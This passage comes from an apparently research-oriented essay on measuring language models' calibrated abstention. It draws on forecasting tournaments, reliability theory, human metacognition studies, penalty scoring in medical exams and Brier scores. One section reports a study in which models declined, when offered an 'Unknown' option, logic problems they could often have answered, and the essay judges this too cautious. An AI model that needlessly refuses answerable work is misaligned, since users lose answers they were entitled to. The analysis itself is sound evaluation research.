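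Professionals had won by 11 to 20 points in the three earlier rounds where their lead was significant. By summer 2026, the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, but Wilson reports that the change since spring was also not significant (p = 0.784). Professionals held nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer. Metaculus considers these individual rankings less rigorous than the team comparison, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts someone in the wrong place.

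Ranks in larger tournaments also depend on whom the organizers count. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that a Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup both among all 1,130 entrants (the top 3%) and among the 54 who answered most of the questions (the bottom half). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was first in the summer cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. Five high places are better evidence than one, but they are weaker evidence than they seem if the systems rely on similar models and make similar errors.

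Researchers often compare forecasting systems with a paired bootstrap, which estimates the role of luck by resampling the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a version that takes the difference between two systems' Brier scores on each question, then subtracts the average difference so that the values centre on zero. The test draws 10,000 random samples from these centred values and counts how often a sample's average is at least as large as the observed average difference. The paper notes that this leaves out the randomness in a model's own answers.

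*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses a two-sided resampling test on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions. It resamples the two types separately and keeps clusters of related questions together. Treating related questions as independent would underestimate the role of luck, but clustering can't account for an event that affects the whole set of questions.

ForecastBench also uses a bootstrap to compare AI systems with superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute described these systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and said the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent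 with parity than with an AI lead.

However, a high p-value is weak evidence of parity, because a shorter test is more likely to miss a real difference. To show parity, the institute would need to decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, then collect enough questions to rule out a larger one.

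## Whether a second test gives the same answer

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers rather than noise. The correlation of about 0.70 between scores in one season of the Good Judgment Project and the next is an estimate of it. Reliability describes whether the high scorers in a whole group would also score high on another test, while a significance test compares a particular pair of models. Psychologists have measured the reliability of a skill close to calibrated abstention, telling one's own right answers from one's wrong ones, and found that people's scores change a good deal from day to day.

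### Reliability and test length

Suppose each test-taker's score is a true value plus an unrelated error. If T is the variance of the true values across test-takers and E is the variance of the errors, then

reliability = T/(T + E)

When two tests measure the same true values with equally large, unrelated errors, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability, so researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the true values.

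Making a test k times as long, with more items of the same kind, divides the error variance of the average score by k and leaves T unchanged. If the original test has reliability r, the longer one has

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.50 raises its reliability to 0.67, and doubling the length again raises it to 0.80.

The running example can be extended to a large group of models with the same knowledge, half of which follow the calibrated policy while half guess independently. On 50 items, 25 of them obscure, luck in guessing is the only source of error that affects the ranking. If guesses have a 0.3 chance of being right, T is 0.01 under the net score and E averages 0.0042, so the reliability is 0.70. If they have a 0.45 chance, the reliability is only 0.11. Reaching 0.80 would take 84 items with a 0.3 chance and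 about 1,580 with a 0.45 chance. A paired comparison needs almost the same numbers of items (82 and 1,552) for 80% power when exactly half of them are obscure.

Researchers estimate reliability in two main ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores on two parts of the same session, such as the odd and even trials. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from separate occasions. Tiredness, practice or mood can change a person's score from one day to the next, which lowers test-retest reliability but not split-half reliability, because the change affects both halves of a session alike.

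### Skill at judging one's own answers

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from wrong ones. The simplest is the confidence gap, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

The most widely used measure is the M-Ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ measures how well a person can tell two possible answers apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. An M-Ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and 0 means that their confidence is unrelated to which answers are right.

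Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to the skill by changing the confidence ratings on 2% of trials, lowering the rating by a point if the answer was right and raising it by a point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. The average drop was 0.35 times the measure's ordinary fluctuation with 50 trials and 1.04 times with 400. That increase is close to what we would expect if noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

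Only one dataset was suitable for studying test-retest reliability. In it, 70 people looked at grids of letters online, decided whether each grid held more X's or more O's, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They completed 500 trials on each of six days. Rahnev calculated each measure separately for each day and compared every pair of days. The split-half figures in the table below are averages across all 17 measures and three datasets, and the trial counts are for each half.

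| | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half, average of 17 measures | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Test-retest, M-Ratio | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Spearman-Brown prediction for the M-Ratio, from 0.16 | – | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Test-retest, confidence gap | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The M-Ratio improves with more trials, but more slowly than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The formula assumes that all the noise comes from individual trials. If a person's skill also varies from day to day, with variance D, the test-retest reliability with n trials a day is

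T/(T + D + E/n)

where E is now the error variance of a single trial. Extra trials on the same day shrink E/n but not D, so reliability can never exceed T/(T + D). Fitting this expression to the M-Ratio's results at 50 and 400 trials gives a ceiling of about 0.55. The fit is rough, since it gives 0.25 and 0.34 at 100 and 200 trials, slightly above what Rahnev found. Still, it suggests that no number of trials on a single day would raise the M-Ratio's reliability to 0.80.

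Spreading trials over several days works better than running them all on one day. If the daily changes are unrelated to one another, averaging over eight days of 50 trials each reduces both the daily changes and the trial noise, and the formula's prediction of 0.60 applies. Running all 400 trials on one day gives 0.42.

The confidence gap had a test-retest reliability of 0.75, the highest of any measure of judgment, but part of that may come from skill at the task. The gap grows when the task is easier, so it partly measures how good people are at the task, and d′, which measures task performance, had a reliability of 0.84 at 400 trials. None of the 12 measures designed to separate judgment from task performance reached 0.50. Rahnev wants the result replicated before anyone makes strong recommendations, but notes that a separate study of 25 people also found low test-retest reliability for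 the M-Ratio.

### How many trials the skill requires

Rahnev's split-half figures suggest that 100 trials are enough to measure the skill on a single day. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, reached a less optimistic conclusion from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rate their confidence. Guggenmos calls the results test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that they are split-half figures because they compare odd with even trials. The M-Ratio's reliability was at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Below 400 trials, a person's M-Ratio in one half of the data was typically no closer to their own value in the other half than to the group's average.

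Rahnev attributes the discrepancy to the many studies in the database that mix experimental conditions, and analysed only large datasets with one condition at a time. That may explain some of the discrepancy, but Rahnev's figure of 0.86 at 100 trials is hard to reconcile with the 0.42 at 50 trials. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that doubling the trials would raise the figure only to 0.60, and the measures' fluctuation shrank at about the normal rate over the same range. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (Fox, McDonogh and colleagues, 2024) also reports a split-half correlation of only 0.25 for the M-Ratio on a standard dot-counting task with 105 trials in each half. A minimum of 400 trials is therefore safer, and both Rahnev and Guggenmos recommend at least that many for comparing people.

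Reliability also depends on the difficulty of the task. Guggenmos recommends a task that people get right about 80% of the time. In simulations with 60% accuracy, even 1,000 trials gave a reliability of only about 0.6. When people are mostly guessing, their confidence can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones, because nobody can tell which guesses will be lucky.

Reliability also varied with how studies collected the confidence ratings. It averaged 0.83 where people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, and 0.51 where they rated their confidence afterwards. Guggenmos suggests that people may forget part of what they saw before giving a separate rating. These were different studies with different tasks, though, so the cause is uncertain.

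### Average confidence takes far fewer

Fox and colleagues studied a phone game called Meta Mind, in which players steer a ship towards whichever of two icons has more dots and then rate their confidence. Among 110 unpaid volunteers who played a 100-trial version twice, typically two days apart, average confidence had a test-retest reliability of 0.86. The reliability was also 0.86 among 120 players of a 40-trial version. In Rahnev's six-day dataset, the reliability of average confidence was above 0.86 at every length from 50 to 400 trials.

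The game was far worse at measuring the M-Ratio than at measuring average confidence. In a group of 52 paid participants, the split-half correlation was 0.91 for average confidence and 0.04 for the M-Ratio. The same people also did the longer dot-counting task, and the correlation between their results in the game and in that task was 0.64 for average confidence and 0.03 for the M-Ratio.

The difference arises partly because average confidence uses every trial, while the confidence gap compares two averages that each use only some of them. If a person gets 80 out of 100 answers right, their average confidence when wrong depends on just 20 trials. Assuming ratings are equally scattered for right and wrong answers, the gap's error variance is then 6.25 times that of average confidence. The M-Ratio also divides by d′, which is itself a noisy estimate.

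Measuring a general tendency to be confident therefore takes far fewer items than measuring skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it can't substitute for measuring that skill. Among 3,410 Meta Mind players, average confidence had a correlation of only 0.05 with accuracy, although the game adjusted its difficulty to each player, which kept accuracy within a narrow range. Average confidence was more closely related to players' mental health, and was lower in those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

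For language models, coverage (how often the model answers) resembles average confidence, and selection (which items it answers) resembles the M-Ratio. A few dozen items may be enough to estimate how often a model abstains, but that rate could be stable even if the model chose which items to skip at random.

### What counts as a retest for a language model

Trial numbers from human research don't transfer directly to language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* points out that the M-Ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't offer. If researchers treat right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of results, so the ratio is near 1 however good the model's confidence is. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ approach for AI systems "whenever possible",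 which would include tasks with two options.

The distinction between trial noise and changes between occasions also applies to language models. A model doesn't have good and bad days as a person does, so the evaluator has to decide what should change between the test and the retest. This could be only the random sampling of answers, or also the wording, the items or the model version.

Repeating the same prompts measures only the noise from sampling answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran nine benchmarks five times on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using both the chat websites and the API, the interface that programmers use. On average, two API runs gave an item the same score (right or wrong) 96.9% of the time, and two website runs did so 94.8% of the time.

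Two runs can agree on most items just because the items are easy, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a test is reliable. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each item right on each run, two runs would agree 90.5% of the time.

Rewording the questions is a harder test than running them again. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats agreement between prompts with the same meaning and agreement between repeated runs as separate requirements. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it. That edit changes the meaning slightly, but it shouldn't make the problem harder.

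*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that a test can give nearly the same scores each time it is repeated and still disagree with a second test of the same tendencies. Contreras asked 25 models 300 questions about their own behaviour, such as how readily they refuse requests, and repeated each question 30 times. The models' scores on repeated runs had correlations of at least 0.965. But rating-scale questions and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

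The self-descriptions were highly repeatable, but their average correlation with people's ratings of how the models behaved was only 0.09, so they may not measure behavior. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlation. Contreras used split halves and the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the ratings' reliability at between 0.31 and 0.62, which would allow maximum correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

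A model's score can depend on where it is tested, even when the wording doesn't change. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat websites than through the API. Some models lost much more than others, which changed how they ranked. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points on the website. Adding approximate copies of the websites' hidden instructions to the API prompts made repeated runs about as inconsistent as they were on the websites, but didn't close the gap in accuracy.

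A retest with new items shows whether a result holds beyond one set of questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* measures the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. On 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, the share was 30.0% for Llama-3-Base and 26.3% for Llama-3-Instruct. On 3,000 from Natural Questions, it was 14.5% and 15.7%, so the order of the two models reversed. Correcting the automatic grader also changed the ranking on TriviaQA, where Mistral fell from first to third of the four models.

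Retesting with a new model version is different, because a changed score may reflect a real change in the model. The API scores of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points in either direction. To measure how noisy a test is, an evaluator should keep the version fixed, which can be difficult because, as Lin warns, companies sometimes update models without announcing it. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by sending each question to the websites and the API within seconds of each other.

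The effect of a particular wording or setting acts like D, the variation between days. More items with the same prompt make the score for that prompt more precise, but they don't average out the prompt's effect. An evaluator who can run 400 items and wants a result that holds across prompts would do better to spread them over several wordings, as a psychologist would with 400 trials over several days.

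### Abstentions that recur

A model that declines the same question every time may not be genuinely unsure of the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three models on 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

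Each model then got three more attempts at each problem it had declined. In 66.1% of cases, the model abstained all three times. If each model had abstained at random, at its overall rate for that set of problems, the expected figure would have been 8.2%.

The abstentions were clearly repeatable, but the 8.2% baseline is easy to exceed because it assumes that a model is equally likely to abstain on every problem in a set. Suppose instead that a model has a 0.9 chance of abstaining on each of 38% of the problems and never abstains on the rest. It would abstain about 34% of the time overall, yet it would abstain three more times on 73% of the problems it had declined. The high rate of recurrence shows that abstention depends on the problem, but it doesn't show whether the reason is genuine uncertainty or a misplaced reaction to the prompt.

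Ling and colleagues have better evidence that the prompt was partly responsible. When they removed the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the problems they had declined right, compared with 50% for random guessing. (The 66% is close to the recurrence rate only by coincidence.) If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew the answers to about 32% of the problems they had declined.

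Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by no more than 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models apparently responded more to the presence of a third option than to its wording.

The prompt caused only some of the abstention. On problems where "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, far more often than on the others. They also abstained more on problems that required more reasoning steps. On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time.

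Whether these abstentions were mistakes depends on the threshold. With a 66% chance of being right, answering would gain an average of 0.32 points per problem under the net score, so declining was too cautious overall. At a threshold of 0.75, declining would have been better, except on problems where the model knew the answer. Ling and colleagues didn't state a penalty for errors, so the models had no rule for when to abstain.

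Repeating the test with the same prompt would mostly reproduce the same abstentions, including unnecessary ones. Evaluators can detect unnecessary abstentions by changing the options or requiring an answer. Moon produced a jump in abstention by adding one line, which is another reason to vary the prompt before attributing a stable abstention rate to the model alone.

### Why the mix of models matters

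Reliability depends on how much the models' true scores differ as well as on how noisy the test is. If every model in a group had the same true score, T would be zero and so would the reliability, however many items the test had. In the running example, the 50-item test has a reliability of 0.70 when half the models guess and each guess has a 0.3 chance of being right. When nine in ten models guess, the reliability is 0.32.

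The same thing happens with people. *Development and Validation of the IC3* describes an online set of cognitive tests for stroke patients and reports the scores of a comparison group that took it twice. On nine of the 18 tasks, scores varied widely from person to person, and the correlations between sessions ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. On eight others, most people scored near the maximum, and the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.36, although the group's average hardly changed.

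Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared API rankings with website rankings. The rank correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where accuracy ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from about 92% to 96%. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only seven models, and they reflect differences between the API and the website as well as noise. Small changes in accuracy are enough to reorder models that score as close together as they did on MMLU, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that its questions give erratic results.

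Reliability figures can mislead in the same way when a language model grades other models' answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that such a figure may describe the set of answers more than the grader. If one grader with one prompt scores all the answers, the data can't show how much the scores depend on that grader, because there are no other graders to compare it with.

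Adding a few very weak models can raise a benchmark's reliability without helping evaluators separate the strongest two. Rahnev similarly points out that comparing one person's results under different conditions requires precise measurement, but not a wide spread of ability across people. For comparing two particular models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is therefore more informative than a reliability figure from a larger group.

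## What exams with a "don't know" option have shown

Examiners have deducted points for wrong answers since the early 1900s, so there is plenty of evidence on how penalties affect scores. Some of the best comes from medical training in the Netherlands, where large groups have taken similar tests with and without a "don't know" option.

### A penalty that cancels blind guessing

Exams with a "don't know" option usually use formula scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, an omitted item earns 0, and a wrong answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) points. A blind guess has one chance in k of being right, so it earns 0 points on average.

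With four options, each wrong answer loses a third of a point. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of someone who gets 18 items right and 6 wrong on a 40-item test and omits the rest, for a score of 18 − 6/3 = 16. Someone who knew nothing and guessed on all 40 would average 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of zero.

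Guessing raises the expected score once the test-taker can rule out an option. In another of Frary's examples, someone eliminates one of the four options on each of 15 items and guesses among the other three. On average, they get 5 right and 10 wrong, a gain of 1⅔ points. The penalty sets the threshold for answering at a 1/k probability of being right, which is 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for true-false questions. For true-false questions, formula scoring is the same as the net score.

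If the items in the running example had four options, formula scoring would favour the guessing model. Its chance of answering an obscure item correctly is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so it would average 0.47 points per item, compared with 0.43 for the model that declines those items. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,300 items, because 0.3 is so close to 0.25.

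For years, examiners told people not to guess if they were unsure. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out in 1967 that people who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able people who obeyed it. Most later instructions encouraged guessing whenever a test-taker could eliminate an option.

### Lord's argument for the penalty

The original case for formula scoring assumed that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this "usually totally implausible" and proposed a different assumption. As Koball (1988) states it in *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, when wrong answers carry the penalty, people omit only the items on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. If this is true, the formula score is more reliable than the number-right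 score, which counts only correct answers and gives people no reason to omit anything.

The argument works because an omission and a blind guess have the same average score, zero, but only the guess adds noise. With four options, the variance of a blind guess's score is ¼ × 1² + ¾ × (⅓)² = ⅓.

Suppose that everyone taking a 100-item test has no idea about 30 of the items. Guessing on them adds 30 × ⅓ = 10 to the error variance of the total score. If the other 70 items contribute an error variance of 20, and people's true scores have a variance of 40, the reliability is 40/60 = 0.67 when people omit the 30 items and 40/70 = 0.57 when they guess. Because guessing makes the error variance 30/20 = 1.5 times as large, the test with guessing would need 150 items to be as reliable as the 100-item test with omissions.

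Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, noted that the loss from abandoning formula scoring usually looks small when expressed as a drop in correlation, but can look large when expressed as test length.

### What people leave out

Researchers can test Lord's premise by asking people to answer the items they omitted. If the premise holds, those answers should be no more accurate than chance. Early results conflicted, according to Frary's review. Cross and Frary (1977) found that people beat chance, and linked the gains to personality. Angoff and Schrader (1984) used large samples and saw no reason to believe that people beat chance, but in Albanese's (1986) reanalysis of their data, one phase of the study suggested that people had.

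Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, studied medical students at Maastricht University who took true-false tests after a second-year and a third-year module. The students first answered "true", "false" or "don't know", then replaced every "don't know" with a guess. These guesses beat chance by 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points. Answering everything raised the average net score by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 11 points. The penalty for wrong answers therefore put cautious students at a disadvantage, but usually a modest one.

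Language models can also decline items on which they would beat chance, as in the logic experiment by Ling and colleagues. That experiment had no stated penalty, so this kind of caution can occur without one.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, reported a larger bias among 337 Dutch radiology residents. They split 200 true-false items into two similar halves. Each resident took one half with formula scoring and a "don't know" option, and had to answer every item in the other half. The order of the halves was random. After allowing for training length, gender and group, the score on the forced half explained 27% of the variance in formula scores. How often residents chose "don't know" explained another 8%, which Ravesloot and colleagues attribute largely to differences in risk avoidance. Among men with equal scores on the forced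 half, each extra percentage point of "don't know" answers was associated with a formula score 0.39 points lower.

The average scores suggest that the bias was smaller than this. Residents chose "don't know" on about 28% of items. If each of those replies had lowered the score by 0.39 points, forcing residents to answer would have raised the average net score by about 11 points. But the average was 32.9 under both conditions, as Lord's premise predicts. A likely explanation is that the forced half measured knowledge imprecisely, so frequent "don't know" replies also identified residents who knew less than their forced score suggested. Some of the 8% would then reflect knowledge rather than caution. The averages aren't conclusive either, because everyone took the forced half second and tiredness could have hidden a gain.

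*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against Lord's premise. Dutch medical schools had replaced a 200-item test that used formula scoring with an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on earlier answers and has no "don't know" option. Van Wijk and colleagues linked the results of 5,914 students at seven schools who had taken both tests.

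Among first-year students with the same score on the old test, those who had omitted one standard deviation more items scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new one. The effect shrank each year, to 0.22 in the fifth. If students had omitted only items they would have guessed blindly, extra omissions shouldn't have predicted higher scores on the new test. Imprecise measurement of knowledge is unlikely to explain the effect, because students who omit more usually know less, so the imprecision would push the result in the opposite direction.

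The pattern was less clear within subgroups. One cluster of 236 fifth-year students rarely omitted items and scored above average on the old test but below average on the new one. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that these students used the "don't know" option strategically. But they formed the clusters partly from scores on the new test, which can distort relationships within each cluster. They also did not directly measure the students' strategies or attitudes to risk.

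### What happened to reliability

Muijtjens and colleagues and Ravesloot and colleagues both found formula scoring more reliable than number-right scoring. Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found number-right scoring more reliable. They gave 298 students from four Dutch medical schools 100 items under each rule, and half the students started with formula scoring and half with number-right scoring. The study by van Wijk and colleagues did not compare the reliability of the two formats.

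The last column of the table gives the Spearman-Brown estimate of how much longer the less reliable format would need to be to match the other's reliability.

| Test | Formula scoring | Number-right scoring | Extra items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muijtjens and colleagues, second year | 0.72 | 0.66 | 32% more with number-right |
| Muijtjens and colleagues, third year | 0.74 | 0.66 | 47% more with number-right |
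| Ravesloot and colleagues, average of ten groups | 0.74 | 0.62 | 74% more with number-right |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, test 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 48% more with formula |
| Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, test 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 36% more with formula |

The Maastricht results fit Lord's argument. When Muijtjens and colleagues kept only items close to the core of each module, where students probably had less need to guess, the advantage of formula scoring shrank to 0.04 and 0.05. That is still equivalent to adding 27% and 29% more items, which illustrates Lord's point about test length.

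Removing blind guesses could also explain most of the gain in reliability among the radiology residents. If residents omit 28% of the items instead of guessing, the noise falls by roughly 30%, which would raise the reliability from 0.62 to about 0.70. It actually rose to 0.74. Stable differences in caution might explain the remaining 0.04, but the calculation is too rough to be sure.

The 2017 study is harder to compare with the others because Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues used the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, and dropped items that gave odd results. For some of these items, students who answered wrongly were more able on average than those who answered correctly. They dropped 16 and 20 items from the two formula-scored tests but only 6 from each number-right test. With equal numbers of items, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80 for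 formula scoring, which closes part of the gap with number-right scoring.

They also coded a correct answer as 5, "don't know" as 4 and a wrong answer as 1, 2 or 3, depending on the penalty. For a four-option item, this puts "don't know" halfway between wrong and right, while the exam's scoring rule puts it only a quarter of the way from wrong to right. The reliability figures are therefore for a score that gives more credit for abstaining than the one the students were trying to maximize. Still, many more items behaved oddly under formula scoring, which suggests that the penalty can disrupt the link between ability and answers.

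### How willingness to take risks can raise reliability

Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the higher reliability in earlier studies might partly reflect risk-taking. This is possible because every stable difference between test-takers' scores counts toward reliability, whether or not it comes from what the test is meant to measure.

Suppose that differences in knowledge contribute 6 to the variance of the scores and noise contributes 4, so the reliability is 0.60. Now suppose a penalty leaves the noise unchanged but adds a variance of 2 from stable differences in willingness to take risks, unrelated to knowledge. The reliability rises to 8/12, or 0.67, the same improvement as making the test a third longer. But the score is a worse measure of knowledge, because knowledge now accounts for 50% of the variance instead of 60%.

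Ravesloot and colleagues estimated reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items in a single sitting rank people. A resident who is cautious throughout that sitting will raise alpha even if they are bolder the following year.

The same thing can happen with language models. In the running example, the guessing model and the model that tosses a coin have the same knowledge, and both are bad at choosing which items to answer. The guessing model scores higher only because it answers more often, and that difference will reappear on every retest. Adding items would make an evaluator more certain of the ranking, but it wouldn't show that either model has more knowledge or is better at assessing its own answers.

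### The case for and against penalties

Researchers who simulate test-takers disagree about whether penalties for wrong answers are worthwhile. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, favour a relatively high penalty. They find that its bias against people who avoid risk is small compared with the measurement error it prevents. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, conclude that any penalty does harm, and that the bias and variance of the scores grow with its size.

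The disagreement depends partly on how simulated test-takers respond to risk. Budescu and Bo use prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If losing a point feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer works like a two-point penalty. A test-taker will then answer only when at least two-thirds sure, even though answering raises the expected score whenever they are more than half sure.

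Explaining the rule may not fix this. In *Shut Up And Guess*, the blogger Yvain describes a 150-item true-false exam that deducted only half a point for a wrong answer, so a blind guess gained a quarter of a point on average. Yvain explained this to about five classmates, and none changed their approach. One had left 30 items blank, giving up an expected 7.5 points. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why examiners can't assume people will follow the best strategy once they know the rule.

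*Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests* (Direr, 2025) finds that the best scoring rule depends on the length of the test. Short tests should give some credit for omissions, because they have too few items for lucky and unlucky guesses to balance out. Very long tests should discourage omissions, to learn what people would have answered. In Direr's simulations, encouraging everyone to answer became efficient only above about 80 items. Formula scoring and number-right scoring both needed about 30% more items, on average, than the best rule. The 80-item cutoff is specific to Direr's model, but the reason for it is more general, since lengthening a test reduces the noise from guessing but not the bias from caution.

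This favours counting correct answers on a long test if an evaluator only wants to measure knowledge, but that method is no use for measuring abstention. Ravesloot and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variance they treat as bias is part of what an exam should measure if it is also meant to assess how well doctors recognize the limits of their knowledge.

Some objections to penalties, such as loss aversion, depend on human psychology. Frary adds that some people misunderstand the penalty, or agonize over whether to guess and run out of time. People's attitudes to risk also affect how examiners should present the rule. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalizing errors and rewarding omissions are equivalent only for risk-neutral people, and reports a field experiment in which students responded differently to the two. This research on people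 doesn't show that models are loss-averse, and Kalai and colleagues' small trial with language models suggested similar performance under both rules.

Other findings don't depend on psychology. A blind guess adds the same noise whether a person or a model makes it, and a stable tendency to answer too often or too rarely can raise reliability whether it comes from personality, training or a prompt.

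To compare the two scoring rules, Frary imagines people who take a test twice and "through some magic" forget the first attempt. A language model can do this if it has no access to its earlier session. Evaluators can therefore rerun a test without allowing abstention, which doubles the number of replies but requires no extra items.

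## What stated confidence adds and what it costs

An abstention shows only that a model's confidence fell below one threshold, and only if the model followed the rule. A stated probability is more informative. If a model gives an answer with a stated confidence of 70%, an evaluator can count it as an answer at thresholds up to 0.7 and as an abstention at higher ones. One set of replies then provides a score at every threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues reran their models for each threshold. However, checking whether the stated probabilities are accurate can take thousands of items, and the probabilities may be only weakly related to whether the model answers or abstains.

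### One score for every threshold

The Brier score combines the results at all thresholds. At a threshold t, multiplying the usual points by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error. Compared with an ideal policy that gives every right answer and withholds every wrong one, a model loses t points for each wrong answer it gives and 1 − t points for each right answer it withholds.

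Suppose a model states a confidence of q. If its answer is right, it loses points at every threshold above q, where it would have abstained. If its answer is wrong, it loses points at every threshold below q. Adding up twice the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: 2∫(1 − t)dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²

wrong answer: 2∫t dt from 0 to q = q²

These are the two possible values of the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average loss when every threshold counts equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, but states it without the factor of 2.

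Weighting the thresholds differently gives a different score. The logarithmic score, for example, weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that any such mixture with nonnegative weights is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest statements of confidence.

Weighting all thresholds equally is hard to defend if nobody would use most of them. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider when deciding on a biopsy. Flores and colleagues discuss this critique and instead average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. An evaluator can also plot the loss at each threshold to see where poor calibration increases it most. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes this plot, called a Brier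 curve.

### How many items it saves

In the running example, suppose the calibrated model states the true chance that each answer is right, while the guessing model states 90% on every item. The two models state the same confidence on the familiar items. On an obscure item with a 30% chance of being right, their statements would lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 30% and 90%.

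If two models state q₁ and q₂ for the same answer, the second model's Brier score minus the first's is

(q₂ − q₁)(q₁ + q₂ − 2X)

where X is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average difference is zero when the chance of being right equals the midpoint of the two statements. Comparing Brier scores therefore takes as many items as comparing abstentions at a threshold equal to that midpoint, and the earlier sample-size formula applies.

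| Chance that a guess is right | Confidence the guessing model states | Midpoint | Obscure items needed, Brier score | Obscure items needed, net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 18 | 41 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 105 | 41 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 38 | 776 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 776 | 776 |

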